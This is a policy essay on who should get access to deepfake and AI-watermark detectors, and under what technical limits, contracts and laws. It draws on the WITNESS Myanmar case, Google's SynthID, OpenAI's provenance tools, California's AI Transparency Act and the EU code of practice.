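In this case the false alarm cast doubt on a military government's evidence, but the same mistake could discredit real footage of soldiers attacking civilians. This is one form of the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to dismiss real footage as fake. WITNESS argues that much of the harm falls on journalists and citizens with little power, because others can keep demanding that they prove their material is real.

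Stray and colleagues add that access to the best detectors is uneven between rich and poor countries, and that the most marginalised groups tend to lack forensic training and contacts with people who have it. People whom WITNESS consulted in Brazil, Africa and Asia questioned whether the tools suited their problems. They wanted more help with real videos that had been lightly edited or falsely captioned, which a detector that looks for signs of AI generation won't catch.

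Ordinary entry requirements can unintentionally widen the gap. BSR, a consultancy, found this in Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme in which companies share warnings about child abuse. Participants must have content policies and a way for users to appeal, and most of the companies that could meet such requirements were large and based in the United States or Europe. BSR expected that admitting smaller companies from elsewhere would make Lantern more effective against abuse, but might also increase the risk to human rights.

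The requirements BSR describes protect users, so waiving them would be a bad way to include more companies in poorer countries. An owner can instead help applicants meet a requirement. Coop does this for OpenAI's detector by supplying the review software that small platforms lack. For a newsroom with poor security, the owner could offer a hosted service with strong login protection, so the newsroom never has to store the tool.

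Some groups will still fail any reasonable test, and they need someone to send doubtful material to. WITNESS called for a standing group of forensic experts who could assess claims of high public interest, and gave the Myanmar video as an example. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force now offers such a service to journalists and fact-checkers. A reporter in Yangon would need a contact at the Force, but not a licence, a corporate address or much forensic knowledge. The experts have time for only some cases, so whoever chooses those cases also controls access.

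### Does a working restricted tool beat a broken public one?

The Myanmar case is weaker evidence for restricting detectors than it seems. People who favour restriction often answer complaints about exclusion by saying that a restricted detector that works is better than a public one that doesn't, and WITNESS itself concluded that open tools offered without support are "more dangerous than useful". But there is no sign that anyone had altered the Myanmar video to fool the detector, so untrained users of a restricted tool with the same weakness could have got the same wrong answer. The users lacked training and an expert to consult, and either a trusted-access programme or a course for users of public tools can supply both.

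The reply also assumes that the restricted tool works, and it may not work equally well for everyone it is meant to protect. OpenAI tested its abuse-image detector on images labelled by the apparent race of the child. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images of children labelled Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those of children in other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images of Black children, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. If the test images resemble those in circulation, the detector gives Black children much weaker protection. ROOST also reports that the detector does worse on images of the youngest children.

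Restricting the detector didn't cause this gap, and publishing the weights wouldn't close it. Outsiders know about the gap only because OpenAI published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST calls the card the first for any detector of abuse images. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that no one can tell whether competing products do better, because their makers publish nothing comparable. An owner that defends restricting its tool by saying that it works should have to publish results for each group that depends on it. Catching 61.3% of new images is still a large improvement for a platform that previously had only hash matching.

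An outlet that can't get into the programme benefits from a restricted detector only if approved experts check videos for it. Suppose the detector catches 90% of fakes, but the experts have time for only one in five of the outlet's doubtful videos. If the outlet chooses which videos to send at random, it catches 18% of its fakes. A public detector that catches 40% would do better, provided the staff know how to read the results. Expert help becomes more useful if the outlet has only a few doubtful videos, or can tell which would do the most damage and send those. Expert help therefore suited the Myanmar video, but wouldn't suit a local paper that receives hundreds of clips a week.

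Similarly, many participants in WITNESS's focus groups leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary, but they also wanted open tools for the most vulnerable and poorly funded groups, whom intermediaries are most likely to overlook. Both are possible if the owner of a strong restricted detector also supports a weaker public one. Users of the public tool then need a clear warning about what it misses.

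### A fair procedure

Applicants need to know the criteria before they apply. The Tech Coalition's *Membership criteria* lists nine, which apply to current members as well as applicants. By contrast, Microsoft keeps sole discretion over access to PhotoDNA, so it can refuse a company that meets all its criteria. Owners who worry that published criteria help impostors prepare can publish what they require and keep confidential how they check it, for example how they tell a real newsroom from a website set up last week.

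A refused applicant also needs to know why. A newsroom with the wrong kind of email address can then fix the problem in a day, while one in an excluded country can look for an eligible partner instead. If the tool's owner suspects that an applicant is a front for forgers, it could give only a general reason, because a detailed one would help the forgers apply more convincingly next time. The owner could show the evidence to whoever hears the appeal.

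The person who hears an appeal shouldn't be the one who made the original decision, and should have a deadline. An appeal that takes two months is no use to a newspaper that needs to check a suspicious video before an election on Sunday. While the appeal is pending, the tool's owner could let the newspaper send urgent items to an approved user for checking.

Approval should also expire unless the owner renews it, because recipients change. Newspapers are sold, and journalists leave for jobs in public relations. Requiring a corporate email address helps a little, since employers usually close the mailbox when someone leaves. But a Google Account linked to that address may keep working afterward, so Google would need to recheck periodically.

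The criteria need reviewing too, and the owner can start by publishing how many organisations applied and how many it refused, by region and type. If it admitted 150 of 200 European applicants and 12 of 40 African ones, the difference would be a reason to check whether the criteria were unfair, though it wouldn't prove that they were, as the applicants may have differed in other ways. These figures leave out newsrooms that saw the conditions and didn't apply, or never heard of the programme. The owner would have to ask hubs in each region to identify them.

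## What should recipients be allowed to do with a detector?

After approving a newsroom, a detector's owner has to decide what access to give it. The owner could provide a full copy of the software, a login with a daily limit, or just the address of an expert who will check suspicious videos. That choice determines how much harm a thief could do with the newsroom's access and whether the owner could revoke that access.

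### Six levels of access

Stray and colleagues describe six levels, from handing over everything to sharing nothing:

| Level | What an honest user gains | What a thief gains | Can the owner withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, training data and working software | Unlimited use, and the means to build a better detector | The detection method, and clues to blind spots that the training data left | No |
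| Downloadable program | Unlimited use | Unlimited attempts at evasion, and a program to take apart | Only if the user cooperates |
| Open service | Checks without an application | Repeated attempts, unless the owner limits them | Yes, but the user may open another account |
| Secured service for vetted users | Checks with a tool too sensitive to open to everyone | The use of a stolen login until the owner notices | Yes |
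| Detection on request | An analysis by an ally who has better access | An occasional answer, if the thief can pose as an honest user | Yes, by declining requests |
| Developer only | Nothing directly | Nothing, without breaking into the developer's systems | There is nothing to withdraw |

Risk drops most between the downloadable program and the open service, because the owner keeps the software from the open service onward. An owner can build an expiry date into a downloadable program, but a thief who takes the program apart may be able to remove the date.

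A higher level isn't always more useful. Source code and training data let a research group adapt a detector to a language that its developers neglected, but a newsroom without programmers would gain little from them. Stray and colleagues argue that users also need training, as well as support from organisations that can run the servers and maintain the software. For some detectors, almost no recipient should be given the top level. Sharing the training data of an abuse-image detector, for example, would mean distributing the images.

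### Technical limits on a service

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend a fairly strict form of secured service, in which trusted partners get a detector with a query limit and no confidence scores. They want the detector's owner to know each partner, so that a forger can't get around the limit by opening more accounts.

**Query quotas** make attacks slower and more expensive. A generous quota keeps honest users from running out, but it also leaves more unused queries for anyone who steals a login. If a newsroom checks 20 files a day and its limit is 1,000, a thief can make 980 queries a day without exceeding the limit. The detector's owner could instead set the limit at 60 and raise it on request before an election.

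A separate limit on similar files also helps. On a busy night, a newsroom might check 300 different videos, while a forger might submit 300 versions of one. Perceptual hashes can group near-identical files, so the owner could allow hundreds of different files a day but only five versions of each. This would occasionally inconvenience a fact-checker tracing how a viral video changed as people copied it.

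**Coarse verdicts** give the user an answer such as "fake" or "real" without the score behind it. Young and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the score to build an imitation of the detector. But without it, honest users can't tell a borderline case from a clear one or choose their own cutoff. A newsroom looking for leads may accept many false alarms, while a platform that removes posts automatically can accept very few. The detector's owner can reduce this problem by setting a different cutoff for each recipient.

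A service can also answer "can't tell". Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a way to do this for Google's image watermark. They compare an image's score with the scores of images known to lack the watermark. If n such images are available, and k of them score at least as high as the new one, then

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high, p is 0.05%, so an unmarked image would rarely score this high. The researchers make a similar comparison with marked images. If the score would be unusual for an unmarked image but not for a marked one, the detector reports a watermark. If the score would not be unusual for either, the detector can answer "can't tell". That answer gives honest users a useful warning, but a forger who sees "watermarked" change to "can't tell" learns that the last edit helped. An owner worried about this could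 give the "can't tell" answer only to vetted users.

Live services differ in how much they reveal. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the developer guide to its checking service, lists only two outcomes for a watermark, "detected" and "not detected", with no confidence score, though the service may also report the model and the time of creation. Google's SynthID Detector also highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark, according to Kohli. This helps a journalist who suspects that someone pasted an AI-generated object into a real photograph, but it also shows a forger where to focus their edits.

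**Logging and monitoring** help the owner find misuse that stays within the quota. A log can record which account submitted a file, when, and what the verdict was. If a forger later claims to have tested a fake, the owner can search the log for it. Monitoring the log can also reveal an attack in progress, such as an account submitting slightly altered versions of one image. Gowal and colleagues report that filters meant to catch malicious inputs have proved ineffective, so an owner may do better to watch how an account behaves over time.

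Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose forgers control 2 of 1,000 accounts, and a monthly check flags 90% of forgers' accounts and 1% of honest ones. It will flag about ten honest users for every two forgers, so the owner should slow a flagged account and call its holder before closing it. Monitoring also fails against patient forgers, who can experiment on a similar public detector and submit only the finished fake.

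**Delayed answers** work well against attacks in which each attempt depends on the previous answer. If every answer takes a day, an attack with 2,000 steps takes more than five years. The delay does much less to stop a forger who submits 100 versions at once, since all the answers arrive the next day, so owners also need a quota. A researcher can wait a day, but a reporter with a deadline often can't, so owners should probably reserve the delay for accounts that are new or show unusual activity.

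A detector that is harder to fool needs less protection from its users. Young and colleagues trained a detector on images altered to deceive it, and the success rate of an attack without inside knowledge fell from 41% to 2%. They expect this to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers, so such training can justify a larger quota but not the release of the weights.

### The privacy cost of an upload

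Suppose a soldier sends a reporter a video of an officer beating a prisoner. To check it with a hosted detector, the reporter has to upload it to a server run by someone else. The file may show the soldier's face or include the phone's location. Even if nobody at the company that owns the detector watches the video, the log records that the newspaper has it before the newspaper has published anything. A government could demand the log, or a hacker could steal it. The reporter might also be investigating the company that owns the detector.

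An owner can promise to delete the files. Google has a detector that looks for traces of AI generation in images from any company's models, and Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* states that the service doesn't store the images it processes. But an owner that keeps nothing can't tell when someone is submitting the fiftieth version of the same image. Keeping a perceptual hash of each file for a week would solve most of this problem, but it isn't perfectly private. Anyone who already has the video could compute its hash and confirm that the newspaper had submitted it.

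OpenAI has faced the same conflict in its programme for vetted cybersecurity workers. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that the company may restrict some capabilities for customers whose data it doesn't retain, because it can't see what they are doing. That is reasonable for a tool that can help people break into computers. A deepfake detector does less damage if misused, so its owner has a weaker reason to insist on monitoring all use.

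For the most sensitive material, the owner could lend the newsroom a sealed computer that runs the detector without an internet connection. The computer would enforce the query quota, and the videos would never leave the building. But the owner could no longer see the queries, and a thief who opened the computer might extract the weights. This would make sense for a few newsrooms with good physical security. Others could remove location data from a file before uploading it, or submit only the few seconds in question, although a shorter clip gives the detector less footage to analyze.

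### Weaker tools for many users and stronger ones for few

Owners can give different recipients different detectors. Stray and colleagues suggest matching the strength of the detector to the recipient, and letting people with weaker detectors refer cases to people with stronger ones.

InVID-WeVerify, a browser plug-in for checking images and videos, already offers a modest version of this. Anyone can install it, but only registered users can open its detectors for synthetic images and deepfakes, according to Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. The plug-in's Chrome Web Store page also lists a cloned-voice detector among the tools for registered users. EDMO's *The InVID-WeVerify toolbox* (2023), a training announcement from a European network that studies disinformation, describes the advanced tools as reserved for fact-checkers, journalists and researchers.

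Leibowicz and colleagues give a reason to go further and reserve a top tier for very few cases. The rare files they call nation-shaking need leading forensic experts, who can spend a long time on one file with customised tools. A journalist investigating an ordinary suspicious video mostly uses standard tools, while a platform may run a detector billions of times. The expert's detector is therefore much less exposed than the platform's, so its owner can risk making it more informative.

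It would be better to send cases to the experts according to what is at stake than to send whatever the weaker detector flags. If that detector catches 40% of fakes and the experts catch 90% of those they see, sending only flagged cases means the two together catch only 36%, because the experts never see the other 60%. A video that could start a riot should go to the experts even if the weaker detector found nothing.

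Experts can't settle every case either. WITNESS found that some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons such as heavy compression or a lack of suitable training data. Reporters still need to find out who filmed the video and where, and the experts should be free to say they don't know.

Forgers can exploit a tiered system in two ways. They can send a fake to a newsroom's tip line and see whether the newsroom publishes it or calls it false. The answer is slow and the newsroom may ignore the tip, so this is a poor way to run hundreds of tests. If the weaker public detector is a cut-down copy of the stronger one, forgers can also practice on it as often as they like, which is a more serious problem. The owner should therefore build the public tool on a different model.

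### What the contract should settle

Technical limits can't stop an approved user from reading a verdict to a friend or using it to accuse a student, so the contract has to deal with these cases. OpenAI's terms for two services show how different such contracts can be. One service checks images and audio, and the other gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* calls the second programme Daybreak, but the terms discussed here come from a form that used an earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber.

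OpenAI offers its checking service for fact-checking, labelling and content review. It tells users not to query the service repeatedly to reverse-engineer or evade a watermark, and not to infer from a result who made the file. According to OpenAI's *Content Provenance API*, newsrooms, fact-checkers, provenance researchers and regulators can apply to check more images, but routine commercial fraud prevention is generally outside the programme. Academic and research organisations can apply for a text detector, but may not use it commercially or to check students' work for cheating. The cybersecurity terms in OpenAI's participant agreement allow only legitimate, authorised defensive work.

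**Onward sharing.** Participants in the cybersecurity programme may not give their logins to outsiders, or share or sell the capabilities behind them, without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI also tells them not to use the same workspace to run products for customers. If a deepfake detector's contract copied such a rule word for word, it might stop a fact-checker from checking a video for a small newspaper, which is how passing cases upward is supposed to work. The contract should therefore have separate rules for sharing the detector's results and sharing the detector itself.

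Cybersecurity workers already have standard labels for deciding how far information may travel. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* comes from an international association of security-response teams, and version 2.0 has been the authoritative text since August 2022, as FIRST states in its usage guidance. It has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. An owner could apply them like this:

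| Label | Who may receive the information | Example for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The name of a propaganda network that the owner is secretly watching |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A blind spot that the owner hasn't repaired |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | A new evasion tool that threatens a security firm's clients |
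| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | A generator whose fakes detectors often miss |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The detector's error rates |

Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission from the source. The source can add its own restrictions and must make sure that recipients understand the labels.

The definitions may not match what a newsroom expects. If the source doesn't define the community for a GREEN message, recipients should assume it means people in cybersecurity and defence, so an owner writing to fact-checkers needs to name them as the community. An "organisation" can be as broad as the whole membership of an information-sharing group, so even AMBER+STRICT could reach hundreds of people, but a freelancer may not belong to the newspaper's organisation.

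TLP labels suit warnings and reports much better than software. FIRST didn't design them to cover licensing, encryption or how recipients should store information. A label on a copy of the detector wouldn't settle whether the recipient may run it for paying customers or must keep it on an encrypted disk, so the owner still needs a contract.

**Security and reporting.** The cybersecurity terms require participants to tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect somebody has misused a login, and when the information in their application changes. A detector's contract should also require recipients to report wrong verdicts. A newsroom that later discovers who made a video can tell the detector's owner whether the verdict was right, which the owner often has no other way to learn. But recipients should not have to hand over the file, because it might identify a source.

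Recipients should be free to publish the detector's error rates, including ones that embarrass its owner. The owner can ask for time to fix a weakness first but should not be able to block publication, because recipients may be the only outsiders who ever test the detector on real cases.

**Liability.** Under the cybersecurity terms, a participant must cover OpenAI's costs if third parties make claims arising from use that breaks the rules, and the usual limits on the participant's liability don't apply. Governments that can't legally accept this term are exempt. A large security company can insure itself, but a small newsroom that accepted a similar term could be bankrupted by claims after one stolen password. It would also have a strong reason to hide the theft. A better term for small recipients would cap their liability and waive it for honest mistakes that they report promptly.

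The contract should also cover the owner's mistakes. If a newspaper relies on a false alarm and calls a genuine video fake, the person who filmed it may sue. An owner that advertised an error rate without properly testing it should bear some of the cost. The newspaper should bear more if it ignored a clear warning to look for other evidence.

**Expiry.** OpenAI can suspend a participant in its cybersecurity program at its sole discretion and without a refund. A detector's owner needs to be able to suspend access quickly when a login leaks, but a newsroom that loses access halfway through an investigation needs a reason and a chance to reply. When access ends permanently, the recipient should return or delete the software but keep its past results, because it may have to defend a published story years later.

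### Three recipients of one detector

Suppose a company has built a detector of fake video and wants to give it to a newsroom, a court's forensic laboratory and a social platform. The newsroom checks about 20 videos a day, the laboratory checks 20 a month, and the platform receives 50 million uploads a day. The company might draft these terms:

| Term | Newsroom | Court laboratory | Social platform |
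|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Secured service | A fixed version on a sealed offline computer | A copy on the platform's own protected servers |
| Limit | 60 files a day, with five versions of each | Files in assigned cases only | No fixed quota, but only for the platform's own uploads |
| Answer | Fake, no sign of forgery, or can't tell | Full scores, with error rates for similar material | Scores for staff, and none for uploaders |
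| Records | Hashes for seven days, and no stored videos | Full records that stay in the laboratory | Samples of errors and a monthly count of alarms |
| Passing on | May give answers to partners, but not logins | May show results and tests to the court and both sides' experts | May not offer the detector to other companies |
| Publication | May report verdicts alongside other evidence | May testify about methods and errors | Must publish error rates twice a year |
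| Breach or error | Report a stolen login within a day, and errors when known | Tell the court and the owner about any error that affects a case | Report a theft at once, and send examples of missed fakes |
| Liability | Capped, and waived for honest mistakes reported promptly | Whatever the law allows for a public body | High enough to pay for a replacement detector |
| Expiry | One year, renewable | When the last appeal ends | Three months for each version |

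The newsroom gets the least powerful form of access because it needs fast answers about a small number of files. Its limit of 60 files is three times its normal use. It doesn't receive scores, because a reporter under pressure could misread them and a thief could exploit them. The seven-day limit on hashes is a compromise between catching repeated attempts and protecting sources. If a video is too sensitive to upload, the newsroom can take it to an expert with an offline copy of the detector.

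A laboratory needs much more detail because somebody may go to prison because of its results. The defence has to be able to repeat the test, so the version can't change halfway through a case. This conflicts with the owner's need to keep improving the detector. Gowal and colleagues describe a watermark detector that its owner can update continuously, which improves security but could give the same video different verdicts in March and June. The laboratory could run both the fixed version and the latest one, and explain any difference to the court.

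The court might also give a forger legal access to the detector. If the defendant made the fake, the defence's right to examine the evidence could include testing the tool that exposed it. The owner shouldn't try to prevent this by contract, but could ask the judge to let an independent defence expert run the tests in the laboratory, so that the defendant can't take away the software or the scores for altered versions of the fake. A confidentiality label wouldn't guarantee secrecy either. FIRST states that its labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public laboratory might have to release a document marked AMBER.

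Only the platform needs its own copy of the detector for speed. Gowal and colleagues expect watermark detectors to check most of the content that people share on the web, so it matters how much computing each check takes. Sending 50 million private and public videos a day to another company would also seriously harm privacy. But a thief who broke into the platform would get the detector's weights, so the platform has the heaviest security duties and liability. The owner should also give the platform a different model from the one in the court laboratory, so that a theft from one wouldn't fully expose the other.

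The platform also needs a much stricter cutoff. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of its uploads, it would raise about 250,000 false alarms a day, compared with about 5,000 at 0.01%. The stricter cutoff will miss more fakes, so the platform should send borderline videos about elections or violence to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The owner has a good security reason to stop the platform from sharing the detector with other companies, but a clause forbidding the platform to build its own detector would mainly protect the owner's sales.

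## Why have watermark detectors moved from vetted testers to the public?

Most of the limits described so far suit a detector whose owner knows its users. Google and OpenAI both started with selected testers, but by October 2026 anyone could check a file for their watermarks. Neither company published the detector itself. Over the same period, California and the European Union began to require public checks of this kind.

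### From selected testers to everyone

Google announced SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content, in August 2023. In 2025 it opened a web portal, SynthID Detector, to journalists and other vetted professionals. That October, Gowal and colleagues reported that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, while the checking service was still open only to trusted testers.

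Google then added checks to products that people already used. Video checks reached the Gemini app in December 2025, and by May 19, 2026 people had used verification in the app 50 million times, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists checks in Search and Chrome. On October 7, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone platform for everyone. It recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow. The portal had been limited to selected testers for over a year, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

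By the time the portal opened to the public, restricting it to journalists was no longer hiding much from anyone, because a forger could already submit a file to Gemini, alter it and submit it again.

OpenAI also went from selected testers to the public, but with a different kind of detector. The image classifier it offered to selected researchers in 2024 was a forensic detector, which looked for traces that DALL·E 3 happened to leave. OpenAI did not release that classifier to the public. The public tool it previewed in May 2026 looks for two signals that the company adds on purpose: SynthID, which OpenAI adopted for its images in partnership with Google, and Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin stored in its metadata. On July 31, OpenAI added support for audio files and a way for other companies' software to use the checks.

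Watermark detectors are easier to open to the public than forensic detectors because the maker of a watermark designs both the mark and the detector, and can make the mark easier to read if the detector performs poorly. A forensic detector depends on traces that newer generators may not leave. Gowal and colleagues consider forensic detectors generally less reliable, and point out that even a correct "AI-made" verdict doesn't identify which system made the file.

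### What the public can and cannot do

Users of Google's portal must sign in and have a daily limit. The terms ban bulk checking by software. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload once it returns the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. For images, the portal shows only whether it found a watermark, while for video and audio it also shows which segments carry one. When Google announced the testers' version in 2025, it described highlighting the marked parts of files in general, so the public seems to get less detailed results for images than testers did.

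Users never receive the detector's weights, and they can't use the portal to look for signs of AI in unmarked content. Its front page carries the notice "This is not a general AI detector." The portal won't flag a fake from a company that doesn't use SynthID, and it may miss a marked file that has been heavily compressed or edited.

How much a clean result is worth depends on who made the file. Let p be the chance that a file is AI-made before anyone checks it, and c the share of AI-made files of that kind in which the detector would find a mark. Ignoring the rare false alarms,

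chance that the file is AI-made after a clean result = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is AI-made, and that the detector would find a mark in 40% of such pictures. A clean result then lowers the chance to 37.5%, which is modest evidence about a picture that someone made carelessly. Journalists worry most about deliberate forgers, who would choose a generator that adds no mark. The detector would find a mark in almost none of their pictures, so a clean result would leave the chance close to 50%.

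A positive result is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that an AI tool probably made or edited the file, which is less than many people assume. A newspaper might have used such a tool to brighten a genuine photograph. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis written for lawmakers, also describes how forgers can feed a real image into a generator that returns it unchanged except for the watermark. Someone could discredit genuine footage of a crime this way without querying a detector.

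### Google's threat analysis

Gowal and colleagues separate the program that adds the mark to an image from the detector that reads it. A company can keep either one private, offer it to customers or let anyone download it. The threats change with that choice:

| Setting | What outsiders can get | What the owner should worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Internal service, sometimes with public checks | Marked images, and verdicts if the owner allows queries | Removal or forgery by trial and error |
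| Service for customers | The same image with and without the mark, and possibly secrets such as keys | Customers, or thieves with their logins, who learn what the mark looks like |
| Open models | Unlimited image pairs, and the weights | Forgery above all, because removal is very easy |

Image pairs matter because SynthID adds its mark after a generator has finished the picture. Anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and see exactly what the mark changed. In the internal setting, Google keeps the unmarked originals. A customer who sends its own pictures to be marked has both versions of every one. (The trick of passing a real image through a generator would also give an attacker a rough pair, though the generator may have made other small changes.)

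In the open setting, Gowal and colleagues partly give up on preventing removal, since an attacker with the weights can easily compute an edit that hides the mark. They worry more about forgery, and suggest limiting it through the payload, a short message that the watermark carries. The version of SynthID for outside partners can hide 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough to identify a particular customer or model. If the payload depends on a private key, a forger who can add a mark still can't easily add the correct payload. An owner could also store a fingerprint of every image it generates, and accept a mark as genuine only if the image matches a stored fingerprint.

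Google's public portal still belongs in the first row because an internal service, as the researchers describe it, can let end users submit files for checking, provided that the company keeps control of the models, keys and original images. However, a company that uses related watermarks in several settings can't treat them as separate, because an attacker could practise on an open version and then use the same edits against the private one.

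Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible. They mainly aim to make black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit files and read the answers, "computationally infeasible at scale". They consider this more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the weights.

The words "at scale" matter. If an attack needs q queries for each file, and an account can make L queries a day, then removing the mark from N files a day takes

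accounts needed = Nq / L

Suppose an attack needs 2,000 queries, the number that Gesny and Giboulot gave their attackers, and each account can make 100 a day. Removing the watermarks from 1,000 images a day would then take 20,000 accounts, which should stop most spammers. But removing the watermark from a single image would take only 20 accounts for one day, or one account for 20 days. A daily limit is therefore much better at protecting platforms from a flood of ordinary fakes than at stopping one carefully prepared fake meant to influence an election.

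The signature that Google keeps for a day could help with the second case, if Google uses it to notice hundreds of near-identical uploads, but a patient attacker could spread them over several weeks. The calculation also fails if a single edit can remove the mark from every image. Google's defences against this include training the detector on altered images and testing it against attackers who know more than it expects real ones to know. Google also makes each mark depend on the picture, so a pattern copied from one image shouldn't work on another.

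Google can update its detector whenever it learns of a new attack, but it can't change the marks on images already in circulation. A weakness in how SynthID adds the mark would remain in billions of old files. Gowal and colleagues therefore give more weight to threats that only the marking program can address than to those an updated detector can handle.

Google did publish the code for its text watermark, SynthID Text, in 2024. SynthID Text marks a passage by slightly changing how a language model chooses among likely next words. A secret key determines these changes, and the detector needs the same key to recognise them. Anyone can run the code with their own key, but this doesn't let them check text from Google's models, so SynthID Text follows Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well. The image version has no equivalent short key. Neural networks add and read its mark, so publishing the detector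 would give attackers the weights they need.

### What California requires

California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024. AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), a copy of the original text in a database of AI laws, gives a start date of January 1, 2026. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the act and added duties for large platforms, as CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) records. The act took effect at the start of August 2026. The state then rewrote it in SB 1000, which became law on September 30 and applied immediately.

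Section 22757.2 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the maker of a publicly available AI generator to offer a free public tool that checks whether the generator created or altered an image, video or audio file. The rule doesn't cover text. Users must be able to upload a file or give a link to it, and other software must be able to use the tool without going through the company's website. The act doesn't require the company to detect anyone else's content or to publish how its detector works.

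The original act let a company impose reasonable limits on access only to deal with "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of its AI generator. It is debatable whether that covers someone who submits 2,000 versions of a fake to a watermark detector, because the attack is on the detector and may not put the generator at risk. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, also allows limits that prevent malicious misuse of the tool, which gives query limits a much clearer legal basis. A company would find it harder to use the same clause to justify admitting only approved journalists, because the act still requires the tool to be publicly accessible.

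Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's guide, highlights two other changes that affect sharing. The original act covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, while the new one has no minimum. However, a company can now meet its duty by sending users to a suitable tool run by someone else, so a small company that adopts a common watermark doesn't have to build a checking service. This may push many companies towards a few shared detectors like Google's, which would be convenient for fact-checkers but would also let a single successful attack work on many companies' files.

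The new act also forbids companies to require more personal information for access than is strictly necessary to comply with the act. It doesn't settle whether a company may require a phone number for each account to stop people from opening accounts in bulk. A strict reading would protect a source who wants to check a video without being identified, but it would also make it easier for a forger to open many accounts.

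### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, with a grace period until December 2 for systems already on the market. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts and published by the European Commission on June 10, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

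The code and California's law agree on the basic requirement and differ on much of the rest:

| | California's act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video and audio | The same, and text |
| Price | Free | Free, though smaller companies may charge for heavy use |
| Form of the detector | A tool that people and other software can use | A public specification, downloadable software or a hosted service |
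| Access for the general public | Required, with reasonable limits for security | Required if the public may see the content |
| Special access | None | Free and unlimited for named groups |
| Forensic detectors | Not required | Optional, and may be for verified experts only |

A hosted service is enough under both, so neither forces a company to give away its weights.

The named groups include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil-society organisations. Under the European Commission's code, a company that signs must always give them free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". This helps a fact-checker with thousands of files to check after a disaster, but it also removes the query limit from the accounts that a spy would most like to steal. In the example above, one unlimited login would replace 20,000 ordinary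 accounts.

Companies can still require secure logins and look for unusual behaviour. But they must delete each submitted file as soon as the check ends, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. It is unclear whether a fingerprint like the one Google keeps for 24 hours counts as minimal. If it doesn't, a company would struggle to notice an intruder using one of these unlimited accounts.

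The code's rules for text are more cautious. They require a watermark in passages longer than 200 tokens, but because detection may be unreliable, they let a company restrict the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become standard. The groups eligible for this access are largely those that get unlimited queries. The restriction has no fixed end date, and the code doesn't specify who decides when the technology has improved enough.

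European rules open watermark checks to the public but allow access to forensic detectors to stay restricted. Because forensic detectors were not thought mature enough to meet the AI Act's standards, the code makes offering them voluntary and lets companies limit the results to verified experts.

The code also lets a company retire an old detector only if the replacement works at least as well and can still read the old marks. A company that stops offering checks altogether, for example because it goes out of business, must give its detector to the authorities, with safeguards to keep it confidential. These rules guarantee that somebody can still check old files, but they never require a company to release a retired detector to the public.

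### Law, product strategy and technical confidence

The best evidence that law mattered comes from text watermarking. In 2024, OpenAI said it had built an accurate text watermark but was withholding it. People could remove the mark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and the company feared it would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU, "to comply with the EU AI Act". Unlike California's act, the AI Act covers text, and OpenAI acted only where the law required it. Its text detector is open only to academic and research organisations that apply, a kind of restriction the code allows.

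The timing for images and audio is weaker evidence of the same thing. OpenAI previewed its public image tool less than three months before the California and EU rules took effect. On July 31, it opened the checks to other companies' software, days before California began to require this. OpenAI didn't cite the law as its reason for either step, and it may have planned both anyway.

Law explains less of what Google did. The company announced SynthID a year before California passed its act, and let people check videos in Gemini eight months before the act applied. The act was originally due to start in January 2026, so Google may have begun work on the Gemini checks with the law in mind, but it knew about the delay by December 2025. The fines are also small for a company of its size. TechInformed reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day, or about $1.8 million a year for one continuing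 violation.

Google also went further than either set of rules required by building a portal that recognises marks from three other companies, and soon a fourth, as well as its own. Product strategy is the more likely reason. A watermark becomes more useful as more generators add it and more people can check for it, so a public detector helps Google persuade other companies to adopt SynthID. Putting the checks in Search and Chrome also gives people another reason to use Google's products.

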